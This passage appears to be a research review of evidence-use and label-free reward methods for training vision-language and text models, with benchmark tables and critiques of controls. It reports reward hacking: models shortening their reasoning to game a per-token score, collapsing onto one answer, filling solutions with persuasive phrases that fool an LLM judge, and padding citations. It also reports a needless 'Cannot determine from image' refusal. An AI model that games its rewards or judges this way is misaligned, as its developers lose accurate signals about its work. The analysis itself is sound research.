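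| MMBench (general) | 88.0 | 79.4 | 44.9 | 88.6 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 66.2 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 75.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 90.8 | 82.2 | 34.2 | 93.6 |
| Average change | | −1.24 | −21.39 | +11.34 |

The method beats rewarding correctness alone by 12.6 points, far more than any attention reward has achieved in a controlled comparison. Over three runs, its score on each test had a standard deviation of 0.5 or less, so luck in its own training doesn't explain the gap, but the baseline needs a closer look.

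Training on correctness alone cut the MMMU score from 66.2 to 36.0. A drop of 30 points is unusual for outcome rewards, and MMMU accounts for about a third of the gap between this method and *Evidence-RL*. Without MMMU, training on correctness alone would have raised the average score by 2.4 points and *Evidence-RL* would have raised it by 11.6, a gap of about nine.

Retrained VPPO and PAPO fell to similar MMMU scores, 37.3 and 33.2, which suggests a common cause in the set-up. The training questions covered only attributes, counts and positions in photographs, and the listed settings cap responses at 64 tokens, far fewer than a university exam question needs. But the version with the evidence margin gained 9.5 points on MMMU under the same conditions. The paper doesn't explain why practice in finding objects would improve exam results, or why the correctness-only model lost so much.

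That baseline may also have had very little to learn from. In one of the paper's diagnostics, all the responses in 94.9% of groups received the same correctness reward, which gives GRPO no signal to learn from in those groups. A separate sensitivity test in the paper found variation in every group, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. If the first result describes the training run, the paper compares an evidence reward with almost no learning signal. A correctness-only run on questions of intermediate difficulty, like those Ye and colleagues chose, would be a stronger baseline.

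The untrained scores also cast doubt on the 11.34-point gain for Qwen3.5-9B. On the five tests that depend most on looking at the image, the paper scores the untrained model 13 to 26 points below Qwen3-VL-8B, an older and slightly smaller model. Its VLMsAreBlind score, 46.44, is identical to the one given for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another older model, which may be a copying error. If the marking or the prompt held the untrained model back, part of the gain came from recovering ability the model already had. The same method added only 1.33 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, which began with higher scores on those tests, and 4.6 and 5.9 points on the two Qwen2.5-VL models. All three gains are measured against the untrained models, so they don't separate the effect of the evidence margin from that of ordinary outcome training.

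The figure of −21.39 is weak evidence about PAPO in general. The retrained model fell into repetitive loops, and 58% of its responses reached the 24,000-token limit without finishing. Wang and colleagues had warned that larger models need a lower weight or extra penalties. But their collapsed model wrote unpredictable text, and repetition is highly predictable, so this may have been a different failure. A published PAPO model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 2.6 points in *Evidence-RL*'s own tests. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) also trained a 3B model with PAPO as a baseline. On a checklist of visual facts, that model gave only 175 fewer correct responses than the paper's own method, which gave 7,084.

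### Whether the box matters

The evidence margin almost disappears when the box surrounds a random object. The evidence region beat the controls in 63.6% of cases with the proper box and 48.7% with the random one, which is about chance. When blank pictures replaced the photographs, the rate on counting questions dropped from 63.4% to 40.4%. The margin therefore depends on the image content and the choice of region, not just on hiding part of a picture.

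The measure is less sensitive to the exact position of the box. On 41 counting questions, the average margin was 0.386 with the original box and 0.532 after a shift of 20% of the image's shorter side. With so few questions, the increase is probably noise, but the result suggests either that rough boxes are good enough or that the measure is too coarse to detect the difference.

*Evidence-RL* doesn't include a full training run with random boxes, the kind of control that Shrestha and colleagues used on older grounding methods. So part of the gain could come from giving different rewards to responses with the same answer, regardless of what those rewards measure.

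### Scoring the whole chain of reasoning

The version in the table computes the margin on the final answer only. The researchers also trained a version that scored the whole written reasoning, averaging over its tokens. This second version earned more reward in training (0.259 against −0.009), but the model had learned a shortcut.

Words that name objects depend heavily on the image, while connecting words such as "so that is" hardly depend on it. Suppose a response has 40 tokens, of which four score 2 for dependence on the image and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.2. If the model leaves out the other 36 tokens, the average rises to 2, even though the model uses the image no more than before. GRPO reinforces the shorter response, and later responses become shorter still.

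By the end of training, the model's reasoning chains on counting questions averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the version whose reward scored only the answer. On HallusionBench, the averages were 3.8 and 82.1 tokens. When asked how many beds were in a picture, the model wrote only "The beds/2". The other version described a loft bed with an upper and a lower bunk before answering two.

Accuracy suffered much less than the reasoning did. The model with the collapsed chains gained 10.6 points on average, against 11.3 for the other. It scored higher on FREAK, 30.4 to 23.1, but lower on MMMU, 68.2 to 75.7. Training against the answer key kept the answers mostly right, but nothing in the rewards favored keeping an explanation that a person could check. A developer who looked only at the reward and the benchmark average would have thought the run was successful.

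Scoring a short final answer removes the incentive to trim. It also leaves the reasoning out of the evidence term, which conditions the answer only on the image and the question. If the reasoning were included in the test, a sentence such as "so that is two beds" would nearly determine the answer, and hiding the beds in the image would make little difference.

### Blank images

Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank square in place of a picture. One is about the mass of a cement truck, with 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces as the options. The untrained model answered 20 tons, which was marked correct. After training with the evidence margin, the model answered "Cannot determine from image", which was marked incorrect.

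*Evidence-RL* presents this as the behaviour the reward was meant to produce, because the model no longer gives an answer that the image doesn't support. The reply is literally true, but the question doesn't need a picture. Anyone who knows roughly what a cement truck weighs can answer it. Declining here is more like misjudging which evidence is relevant than admitting that necessary evidence is missing. The same reply would be right for a question such as "How many wheels does this car have?" with no car in view.

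The paper gives examples of this behaviour but no rate, so it is unclear how often the model declines to answer, or whether it does so more often when it should. The reward doesn't obviously teach the model to decline, since the training questions had answers in the photographs and the reward as described has no term for declining. The habit seems to be a side effect of training on those questions. It didn't spread to questions without any image, since average accuracy on eight text-only tests fell by only 0.27 percentage points.

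### Faithful-MR1 and its gate

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) hides evidence to decide where to apply an attention reward. Both of its training stages depend on boxes that Gemini 3 Flash drew around the relevant parts of each image after seeing the correct answer.

In the first stage, the model learns from about 6,000 worked examples. The prompt contains a marker token, and in the last four layers a differentiable loss pushes 80% of that token's image attention into the boxes. The model is meant to gather the evidence at this token, before it starts to reason.

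The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each response, the method hides the boxed regions and measures how much the model's prediction changes at every token. It labels the tokens with the largest changes as vision-dependent and computes

g = (average attention to the image from vision-dependent tokens) / (average attention to the image from the other tokens)

A response earns an attention reward of 1 if g is above 2 and its answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. A model could also raise g by attending less to the image at the other tokens. The ratio that Jian and colleagues used has the same weakness.

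The method computes separate GRPO advantages for correctness and attention, then adds them with a weight of 0.3 on attention for the 7B model and 0.1 for the 3B model. If every response to a question is wrong, both advantages are zero, so the attention reward can't become the only training signal, as the bonus in VisualFLIP can. If every response is correct, the attention rewards still differ, so the model can keep learning from questions it has already mastered.

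On seven tests, the 7B model averaged 47.9 after plain GRPO. Adding the first-stage examples raised the average to 48.6, then adding the marker token and its loss raised it to 49.2, and adding the attention reward raised it to 51.3. The attention reward's 2.1-point gain is the largest of the three, though the paper reports no repeated runs.

*Faithful-MR1* didn't test removing the gate, so it can't show whether giving the attention reward for wrong answers would have done harm. It did test different weights for the attention reward, using ten visual variants of each problem. The researchers measured the 3B model's consistency as its rate of getting all ten variants right divided by its average accuracy. Consistency was 36.1% with no attention reward and 37.7% with a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1, which made attention count as much as correctness, it fell below 36.1% even with the gate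 in place. The closest evidence on the gate itself is still the mixed results of Hu and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues.

The researchers attribute their gain to "faithful use", the share of correctly stated visual facts that the model then uses in its derivation. Gemini 3 Flash judged this on 788 geometry and mathematics responses, and the share rose from 63.3% in the untrained model to 66.7%. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 45.1%. But VPPO reached 41.9% accuracy while its share was 62.9%, slightly lower than before training. Most of the accuracy gain is evidently possible without more faithful use. The judge also had the correct answer, which may have made the reasoning behind correct responses look more faithful.

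### Dependence without an answer key

PAPO and *Faithful-MR1* both did worse when the evidence term had too much weight relative to correctness. This suggests, though only indirectly, that training with no correctness reward at all might also work poorly. Ou and colleagues succeeded without an answer reward, but they rewarded attention to a labelled object rather than answers that depend on the evidence, so their result doesn't settle whether rewarding that dependence alone would work.

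Two methods from late 2026 reward dependence on the evidence without an answer key. They train on the unlabelled questions that the model is about to answer. *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) adds a dependence bonus to a reward for agreeing with the model's other responses. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each response on its dependence on the image, its dependence on the question, and the model's confidence in it. It uses the lowest of the three scores as the reward, so a confident response that ignores the image still earns a low reward. But the relabelling argument still applies, because a model that had learned the wrong label for every count would earn the same reward as one that counted correctly.

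## Agreement and confidence in place of an answer key

*Same Answer, Different Evidence* tests training on a dependence reward alone, with no answer key and no vote on the answer. The studies of PAPO and *Evidence-RL* include no such experiment. The average score rose from 63.1 to 64.3 on one small model and from 47.9 to 60.9 on another, gains at least as large as those from a reward for agreement. But training without labels often brings early gains like these, sometimes even when the reward contains no information about the right answer. Knowing how the usual substitutes for an answer key affect a model helps in judging this result.

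### What agreement and confidence rewards strengthen

To reward agreement, researchers sample many responses to a question and compare their final answers. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every response with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. A frequency reward gives each response the share of the group that has the same answer. Suppose a question asks how many wheels a six-wheeled car has, and six of ten responses say "four" while the other four say "six". After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both rewards give "four" an advantage of +0.82 and "six" an advantage of −1.22. The two rewards produce different advantages only when the group contains three or more distinct answers.

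Confidence rewards score a response without a vote, by how strongly the model favoured particular words while writing it, for instance by the average log probability of its tokens. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four such rewards and describes what they share as "effectively sharpening existing preferences".

Sharpening can raise accuracy a lot without teaching the model anything. Suppose a model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer to each question. On 70% of questions it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the rest it does so 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model never solves the other 30% of questions, which it used to get right 30% of the time.

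*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained by majority vote on the test questions. Its average accuracy on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 17.5% to 21.1%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 49.4% to 31.3%.

Some methods combine agreement and confidence. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) weights each vote by how steady the gap between the model's first and second choice of word was throughout the response. It also rewards decisive choices at points where the model was uncertain. This helps if wrong answers come from uncertain reasoning, but a model that answers "four" out of habit may show no uncertainty.

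### How ViDeR combines agreement and dependence

ViDeR, the method in *Same Answer, Different Evidence*, starts from a frequency reward and increases it for responses that depend on the image. It needs no labelled boxes, because it takes the regions from the model's own attention. For each response, it adds up the attention that the reasoning tokens paid to each part of the image and blacks out the 60% that received the most. It then rescores the same text with the altered image. For each reasoning token it computes

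d = max(0, log P(token | full image) − log P(token | altered image))

s = α × d / (1 + d)

where α is the token's probability divided by that of the model's most likely token at that point. The response's score S is the average of s over its reasoning tokens, with more weight on tokens that attended to the hidden regions. If p is the share of responses with the same answer, the reward is

R = p × (1 + S)

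Suppose "six" is the model's first choice and its probability drops from 0.6 to 0.06. Then d is 2.3 and s is 0.70. A hundredfold drop would raise s only to 0.82, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the score as they can in PAPO. The factor α reduces the reward for improbable text.

Since S stays below 1, the bonus can at most double a response's reward, so an answer with fewer than half as many votes as the leading one can never overtake it. With 20 votes for "four" and 12 for "six", a response with the answer "six" would need an S of about 0.75 or more to beat a response with the answer "four" and an S of 0.05. An S that high is unlikely because S is an average over the whole response, and many of the words hardly depend on the image.

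The bonus matters most when every response gives the same answer. The frequency reward is then constant, so S alone determines the advantages. The paper presents this as a strength because training can continue after the vote stops providing a signal. But if the unanimous answer is wrong, training favours the wrong responses that depend most on the image.

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each of eight benchmarks. Seven use multiple-choice questions, and the eighth, CAPTURe, requires a count of objects in a partly hidden pattern. The table gives the averages over all eight.

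| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Frequency, with a penalty for varied answers | ViDeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 63.09 | 62.86 | 64.52 | 65.88 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 74.51 | 74.68 | 72.93 | 75.19 |
| InternVL3-1B | 47.87 | 56.04 | 59.04 | 62.63 |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.30 | 65.13 | 63.98 | 68.66 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 56.14 | 57.32 | 59.00 | 60.84 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 60.95 | 61.39 | 61.63 | 62.26 |

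ViDeR has the highest average score on every model. It leads the frequency reward by 0.6 to 4.7 points, and on the two 2B models most of that lead comes from CAPTURe. There, the frequency reward lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score from 73.7 to 59.4 and InternVL3-2B's from 57.9 to 46.2, while ViDeR raised both at least slightly. On the other seven benchmarks, the frequency reward left the two models' scores about the same. So ViDeR helps partly by protecting against a bad vote on the one test where the model could agree on any number.

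Each copy trained on 20 unlabelled test questions, which also counted towards its score. This overlap has a limited effect on the average score. The 20 questions are 4% of the smallest benchmark and 0.3% of the largest. If a model went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right on every benchmark, its average would rise by 1.7 points. The models could have gained less than that, because they already got many of the questions right before training. The agreement methods trained on the same questions, so their scores include the same overlap.

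### The dependence score on its own

The test of S alone covered two of the six models.

| Reward | Qwen3.5-0.8B | InternVL3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 63.09 | 47.87 |
| Answer frequency only | 64.25 | 58.97 |
| Dependence score S only | 64.28 | 60.92 |
| Both, with random regions hidden | 65.06 | 61.07 |
| Both (ViDeR) | 65.88 | 62.63 |

Used alone, the dependence score matched the frequency reward on one model and beat it by two points on the other. This is the most direct evidence so far that a dependence reward can improve accuracy without a correctness signal. In the physics experiments, by contrast, an attention reward without an answer check achieved nothing.

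The score S rewards confidence as well as dependence, because the factor α gives more weight to words that the model already preferred. Entropy minimisation, which trains a model to be more certain without measuring dependence, raised InternVL3-1B to 56.33 and Qwen3.5-0.8B to 63.62. Training with S alone did better by 4.6 and 0.7 points, so confidence probably doesn't explain all of its effect. A run without α would help separate the effects of confidence and dependence.

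The training was also very short. Each model went through 20 questions twice in batches of four, which gave ten updates at a low learning rate. InternVL3-1B can hardly have learned to read diagrams in so few updates. It more likely began to use abilities it already had but had not shown, perhaps by following the requested answer format more reliably. That fits the condition that a model must already have the skill before a reward for using evidence can help.

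The choice of region accounts for part of ViDeR's gain. Hiding random regions instead kept about half of the improvement over the frequency reward on both models. Adding random noise to the whole picture kept nearly half of it on InternVL3-1B, but on Qwen3.5-0.8B it did worse than the frequency reward alone. The researchers fixed the random seeds and report one run per variant, so differences of a point or less mean little. They repeated the comparison between ViDeR and the frequency reward on InternVL3-1B with five different sets of 20 questions, and ViDeR scored higher each time, but they did not run this check for S alone.

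A high S also doesn't mean that the model understood what it saw. The paper reports one failure in which the model correctly described a woman with a stroller and two men in a doorway, then answered that there were three men. Hiding the people would have made that description less likely, so the response could still get a high S.

### Collapse onto one answer

With longer training, agreement rewards can fail completely. Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by majority vote on 7,500 mathematics problems. The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy on the sampled responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" nearly every time, which was correct for about 2.4% of the problems.

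Ye, Zhang and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. A model uses the same output weights for every question, so when "1" wins the vote on one problem, the update makes "1" slightly more likely on all the others, and it wins more votes there too. Once every response says "1", all the advantages are zero and the reward can't correct the model. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model offers little protection, because it is summed over tokens and changing the answer affects only a few of them.

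The reasoning can stay intact while this happens. One collapsed model, asked for the sum of two numbers, solved the equation correctly, found that the sum was −5/3, and then gave "1" as its final answer.

A stronger starting model slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With 14 billion parameters, accuracy under majority voting rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. Accuracy also fell when the reward scored the reasoning instead of the answer. With each of three process reward models, which are separate models trained to judge reasoning steps, accuracy began at about 53% and fell to between 0% and 2.2% within about 40 training steps. These models don't measure evidence use, but their failure suggests that any reward based only on how a model reaches its answer could also fail.

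ViDeR's runs are too short to show whether it would collapse in the same way, but one result hints that it might. When the researchers raised the number of training questions for InternVL3-1B from 50 to 100, its score on CAPTURe fell from 80.4 to 72.0. They suggest the model may have been drifting towards wrong counts that its responses agreed on.

### Confident errors and a persuaded judge

Confidence rewards fail differently from agreement rewards. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, where agreement is hard to define because two correct programs can look different. With one confidence reward, the model scored 16.6% on new problems after 30 steps, slightly above the 15.4% it reached after 100 steps with a reward for passing tests. Scores with all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the lowest had fallen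 to 9.3% by step 200.

Over the first 100 steps, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under the reward for passing tests. Entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, so the model put little probability on alternatives. In some of the other runs, responses grew to the length limit instead. Confidence rose for right and wrong programs alike, which narrowed the gap in confidence between them and made confidence a worse guide to correctness.

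The model also explored less. With one of the rewards, the share of competition mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. Jin and colleagues then tried to restore the models' performance by switching to a reward for passing tests. A model switched after 50 steps of one confidence reward recovered to 15.1%, about the same as a model trained with the test reward from the start, but a model switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%.

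A third substitute is a language model's judgment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a judge, often the model being trained, "Is the answer correct?" for each solution and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

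Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, because the same empty phrases persuaded most of them. Giving the judge the true answer on 1% of the training questions largely prevented it.

The wording of the judge's question also mattered. Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the prompt during training and a random one at test time. Models rewarded for correctness tended to justify whatever answer they were given. A model whose judge assessed whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even an incorrect one, solved more than 80% of the test problems despite the false hint.

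### Masking the answer

Ye, Zhang and colleagues propose to break the feedback loop by leaving the final answer out of the update. Their method, OM-GRPO, still computes the reward from how often an answer occurs, but training changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and formatting tokens. To raise its reward, the model has to write reasoning that leads to the agreed answer more often, instead of just making "1" more likely in the answer box. The method also shows the model pairs of its own solutions, asks for a short answer based on each pair, and adds these answers to the vote.

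The table gives averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general skills.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 23.96 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| OM-GRPO | 35.19 | 31.21 | 43.25 |
| Correct answers | 35.55 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

OM-GRPO comes within 0.7 points of training on correct answers. The majority-vote scores look respectable because, for methods that collapsed, the researchers report the checkpoint that did best on a validation set with known answers. A developer without an answer key couldn't pick that checkpoint. Removing only the mask from OM-GRPO lowered these averages by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the mask would add little for a developer who always knew when to stop training. Its main value is that developers don't need to know this, since accuracy stayed stable over ten passes through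 the data with the mask and collapsed without it.

With partial masking, training was stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update, slowly got worse at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

The mask doesn't show which answer is right. If most responses miscount the wheels, OM-GRPO strengthens the reasoning that produced the miscount. A model could also state a habitual answer in its last line of reasoning, which the mask doesn't cover, and then copy it into the box. Ye, Zhang and colleagues looked for such a collapse and found that the reasoning within each group stayed varied. Masking should work with ViDeR, whose dependence score uses only the reasoning tokens, but ViDeR's published runs also update the answer tokens.

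### Controls for a claim of success

Accuracy can rise after training for reasons unrelated to what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a model may learn to finish its responses or to state a clear answer. Researchers can test for this with a format-only reward, which the model receives for any properly stated answer, correct or not. A random reward shows what the training procedure does when the reward carries no information.

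Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, ran both controls on a four-billion-parameter model. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers and report a count, sum or similar result. All three trained versions trained on the same 100 problems for 300 steps. Each figure comes from one run. The first column gives accuracy on new problems when the model always chooses its most likely next token.

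| Reward | Most likely tokens | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| Correct answer | 78.7% | over 70% |
| Format only | 63.7% | 60.3% |
| Random | 47.7% | not given |

Only the reward for correct answers helped by the first measure. The format-only reward does not check answers, but it raised accuracy by almost 18 points on the second measure, which averages eight randomly sampled responses. The share of sampled responses with an explicit answer line rose from 77% in the untrained model to 99%. If a study reported only sampled accuracy and had no format control, readers could mistake this gain for better reasoning. Format training may also have helped one of the two models slightly on the physics problems.

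Rewarding correct answers also sharpened the model somewhat. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98% at least once, and the models that Chaudhry trained on correct answers solved about 96%. Training made success more reliable without widening the range of problems the model could solve. But with an answer key, training could favour rare correct answers over common wrong ones, and most of the gain came from the hardest problems.

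The programming study also included a random reward. In a version with longer contexts, the random reward scored 15.2%, the best confidence reward 14.5%, and the reward for passing tests 18.5%. On a four-billion-parameter model, one confidence reward scored 41.5%, compared with 34.6% for the reward for passing tests. This is the study's strongest result for a confidence reward, but Jin and colleagues ran no random control on that model.

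The ViDeR paper has no format-only or random-reward run either. It scores models on their most likely tokens, which rules out the sampling effect that Chaudhry found. But InternVL3-1B may still have mainly learned to answer in the requested form. A more specific control would compute S as usual and then shuffle the scores among the responses to each question. The rewards would keep the same spread but lose their connection to the image, so any remaining gain could not have come from rewarding dependence on the image.

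## Rewards for using and citing text, without reference answers

Rewards for evidence use are easier to apply to text than to images. A document is already divided into sentences, so a model can cite its evidence by sentence number and a researcher can delete exactly those sentences.

### Citing the right sentences

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that needs no labels to train a model to cite its sources. The model reads a long document with numbered sentences and answers a question about it. After each statement in its answer, it gives the numbers of the sentences that support it.

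To score a citation, the method computes how probable the model finds its own statement under different versions of the document. If C is the whole document and E is the set of cited sentences, then

drop = log P(statement | C) − log P(statement | C without E)

hold = log P(statement | E) − log P(statement | C)

The drop is a dependence reward. The hold is high if the cited sentences are enough by themselves. When the two are added, the terms for the full document cancel:

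reward = log P(statement | E) − log P(statement | C without E)

Suppose sentence 3 of a document gives a truck three axles, and sentence 7 puts two wheels on each axle. The model writes "The truck has six wheels", which has a probability of 0.60 with the full document. The other probabilities might be:

| Citation | Probability without the cited sentences | Probability with only the cited sentences | Drop | Hold | Reward |
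|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 3 and 7 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.48 | −0.18 | 2.30 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.10 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| The whole document | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 3.40 |

The reward is correctly higher for the complete citation than for half of it. But it is highest for citing the whole document, because removing it all leaves the model with only its general knowledge. The formula doesn't penalise citing too much, so Chuang and colleagues limited citations of more than one sentence to 384 tokens.

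The reward is used in two ways. In the first, which needs no training, the model writes ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. The second trains the model on pairs of responses, one with the original citations and one with the selected ones. The training algorithm, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the response with the selected citations more probable relative to the other.

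GPT-4o judged the results on five sets of questions about long documents. The citation F1 score combines how fully the cited sentences support each statement with how many of them are relevant. It rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection, 77.9 with training and 79.1 with both. Training barely changed the correctness of the answers. The average score went from 69.6 to 69.8, and no set's score moved by more than two points.

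The reward uses no labels, but the starting model had already learned to cite from about 45,000 examples produced with commercial models. Chuang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a starting model that had learned from automatically generated citations. Its F1 score rose from 65.7 to 69.9 with training, and to 71.5 with both training and selection. Answer correctness again barely changed, from 64.6 to 64.7, although learning to cite had already lowered it from 71.7.

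The model also learned to cite more text as a shortcut. The selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, and after training on the raw pairs, the model's average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. Its F1 score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several passages, fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers then padded the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished the two responses, and the score rose to 71.5. Even with the padding, when the model was trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, the average citation reached 195.2 tokens and the score fell back to 64.4.

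### Why citing is easier to train than answering

The model writes each statement before it chooses the citation, and both responses in a training pair contain the same statements. All the candidate citations are therefore scored against the same claim, so the model can't raise the reward by switching to an unlikely answer, as it can when a dependence reward scores the answer itself.

The reward is also close to the real goal, which is to cite the text behind a statement. Removing that text is a fairly direct test of the citation. If the model multiplies wrongly and writes "The truck has five wheels", sentences 3 and 7 are still the right ones to cite, because the number came from them. A reader who looks them up can find the mistake. The citation reward has therefore worked as intended, even though the model's answer is wrong and a reward meant to produce correct answers would have failed.

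After removing duplicates, Chuang and colleagues had an average of just 4.8 candidates per statement. A model that could already cite had written them all, so the reward only had to rank them. When the researchers instead created the rejected responses by shifting citations at random, the HotpotQA score dropped to about 42, probably because these artificial mistakes differ from the model's real ones.

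### Training answers on a grounding judge alone

A more ambitious experiment trained models to write answers without using reference answers. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied models that search the web and write an answer from the pages they find. They first examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed a correctness check, but 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to a single source, such as one press release.

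Their judge puts each answer through up to six checks, in order:

1. A core claim cites a retrieved document that exists and is about the same subject.
2. At least two of the cited documents support the claim.
3. Those documents have at least two independent origins, such as separate interviews or measurements.
4. If the retrieved documents disagree about the claim, the answer acknowledges it.
5. If the documents agree, the answer claims neither more nor less than they do. If they disagree, it states which source takes which position.
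6. If the documents disagree, the answer weighs their authority, date and consistency sensibly, or admits that it can't settle the question.

The label is the number of the first check that the answer fails, or 7 if it passes every check that applies. The training reward is the label minus 1, divided by 6, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

Zhao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model as the judge. It gave exactly the right label to 83.9% of 1,160 test examples. They used its labels as the only reward for training Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The retrieved documents were fixed in advance, so training could change how Qwen3-8B wrote its answer but not how it searched.

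A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, applied the same six checks to answers written before training and after 200 training steps, using 512 questions. The table gives the number of answers with each label.

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 186 | 42 | 123 | 63 | 53 | 20 | 25 |
| After training | 20 | 4 | 172 | 110 | 123 | 33 | 50 |

The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers with labels 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. A reward with no reference answer clearly improved grounding as these checks define it. The improvement is not just a quirk of the judge used in training, although any flaw in the definitions would also affect Gemini's judgments.

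Most of the improvement came from the first two checks. Before training, 228 of the 512 answers failed one of them, usually because a core claim had no valid citation. After training, only 24 did. Among answers that passed both checks, the mean label rose only from 4.16 to 4.34, and the share with labels 5 to 7 rose from 35% to 42%. If their mean had stayed at 4.16, the overall mean would still have reached 4.02. Learning to cite at least two supporting pages therefore accounts for most of the gain, though Zhao and colleagues are right that it is "not merely citation-format compliance". A control run that rewarded only citing two supporting pages, like the format-only reward in Chaudhry's experiment, would show how much the harder checks add. With a less accurate judge, the share of labels 5 to 7 after training was about ten percentage points lower.

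A model could also raise its label by presenting copies of one report as independent confirmation. Zhao and colleagues describe a test for this based on an "honest ceiling". If all the support in the retrieved documents has one origin, no truthful answer can get a label above 3. A higher label would mean that the judge made a mistake or the model had learned to inflate its evidence. The paper doesn't report the result of this test. The number of answers with label 3 rose from 123 to 172, so many answers stopped at the check for independent origins, but this doesn't rule out inflation among answers with higher labels.

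Zhao and colleagues don't measure whether the answers became more or less accurate. They claim only a gain in grounding, and recommend using their judge alongside a check on correctness. The training also relied on correct answers indirectly, because its questions came from searches in which the assistant's answer had passed the correctness check. The retrieved documents therefore usually contained the information the model needed.

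The relabelling argument that limits dependence rewards does not apply to this judge, because it compares the meaning of the answer with the documents. A model that wrote "five" wherever its sources gave "six" would fail the second check. In effect, the documents serve as an answer key, so a well-supported answer is usually correct when the documents are right, but a false answer can earn full marks when two independent pages contain the same error.

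The judge reads only the question, the documents and the final answer, because the training code removes the model's private reasoning before scoring. A model that answers from memory and then looks for pages that agree would therefore get the same reward as one that reads the pages first. The reward measures the evidence stated in the answer, whereas Chuang and colleagues measured how the text affected the model's own probabilities.

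### Nine ways to teach a model to follow a passage

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a passage or on its memory by making the two disagree. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) took 1,089 facts that a 1.5-billion-parameter model knew and contradicted each one in the prompt. For example, a prompt might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They measured how often the model gave the prompt's answer, out of the cases where it gave either that answer or the remembered one. They compared nine ways of training the model.

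| Training | Followed the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 56.9% |
| GRPO, the same reward with a prompt that stresses evidence | 59.5% |
| GRPO, correct answers plus citations | 56.3% |
| GRPO, correct answers plus dependence on the passage | 57.7% |
| GRPO, reward for the passage's answer when it contradicts memory | 56.6% |
| Worked examples without contradictions | 58.3% |
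| Worked examples with contradicting, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 60.2% |
| Worked examples, mostly with contradicting passages | 62.0% |
| DPO on pairs of answers | 64.6% |

Two of the GRPO versions added a reward for evidence use to the reward for correct answers. The citation reward had half the weight of the answer reward and compared the model's citations with a reference set. The dependence reward had a weight of 0.3 and measured how much more probable the answer was with the passage than without it. A frozen copy of the starting model calculated these probabilities, so the reward measured how much the passage would have helped the starting model, not how much the model in training relied on it. The gains of 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points come from single runs.

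These gains were small partly because of the training questions. They came from HotpotQA, and the researchers had not altered its passages to contradict what the model knew, so the reward rarely depended on whether the model trusted the passages or its own knowledge. Also, on 61.3% of the questions, all eight responses earned the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. Training did improve what it rewarded, raising the model's answer score on HotpotQA from 44.2 to 56.3.

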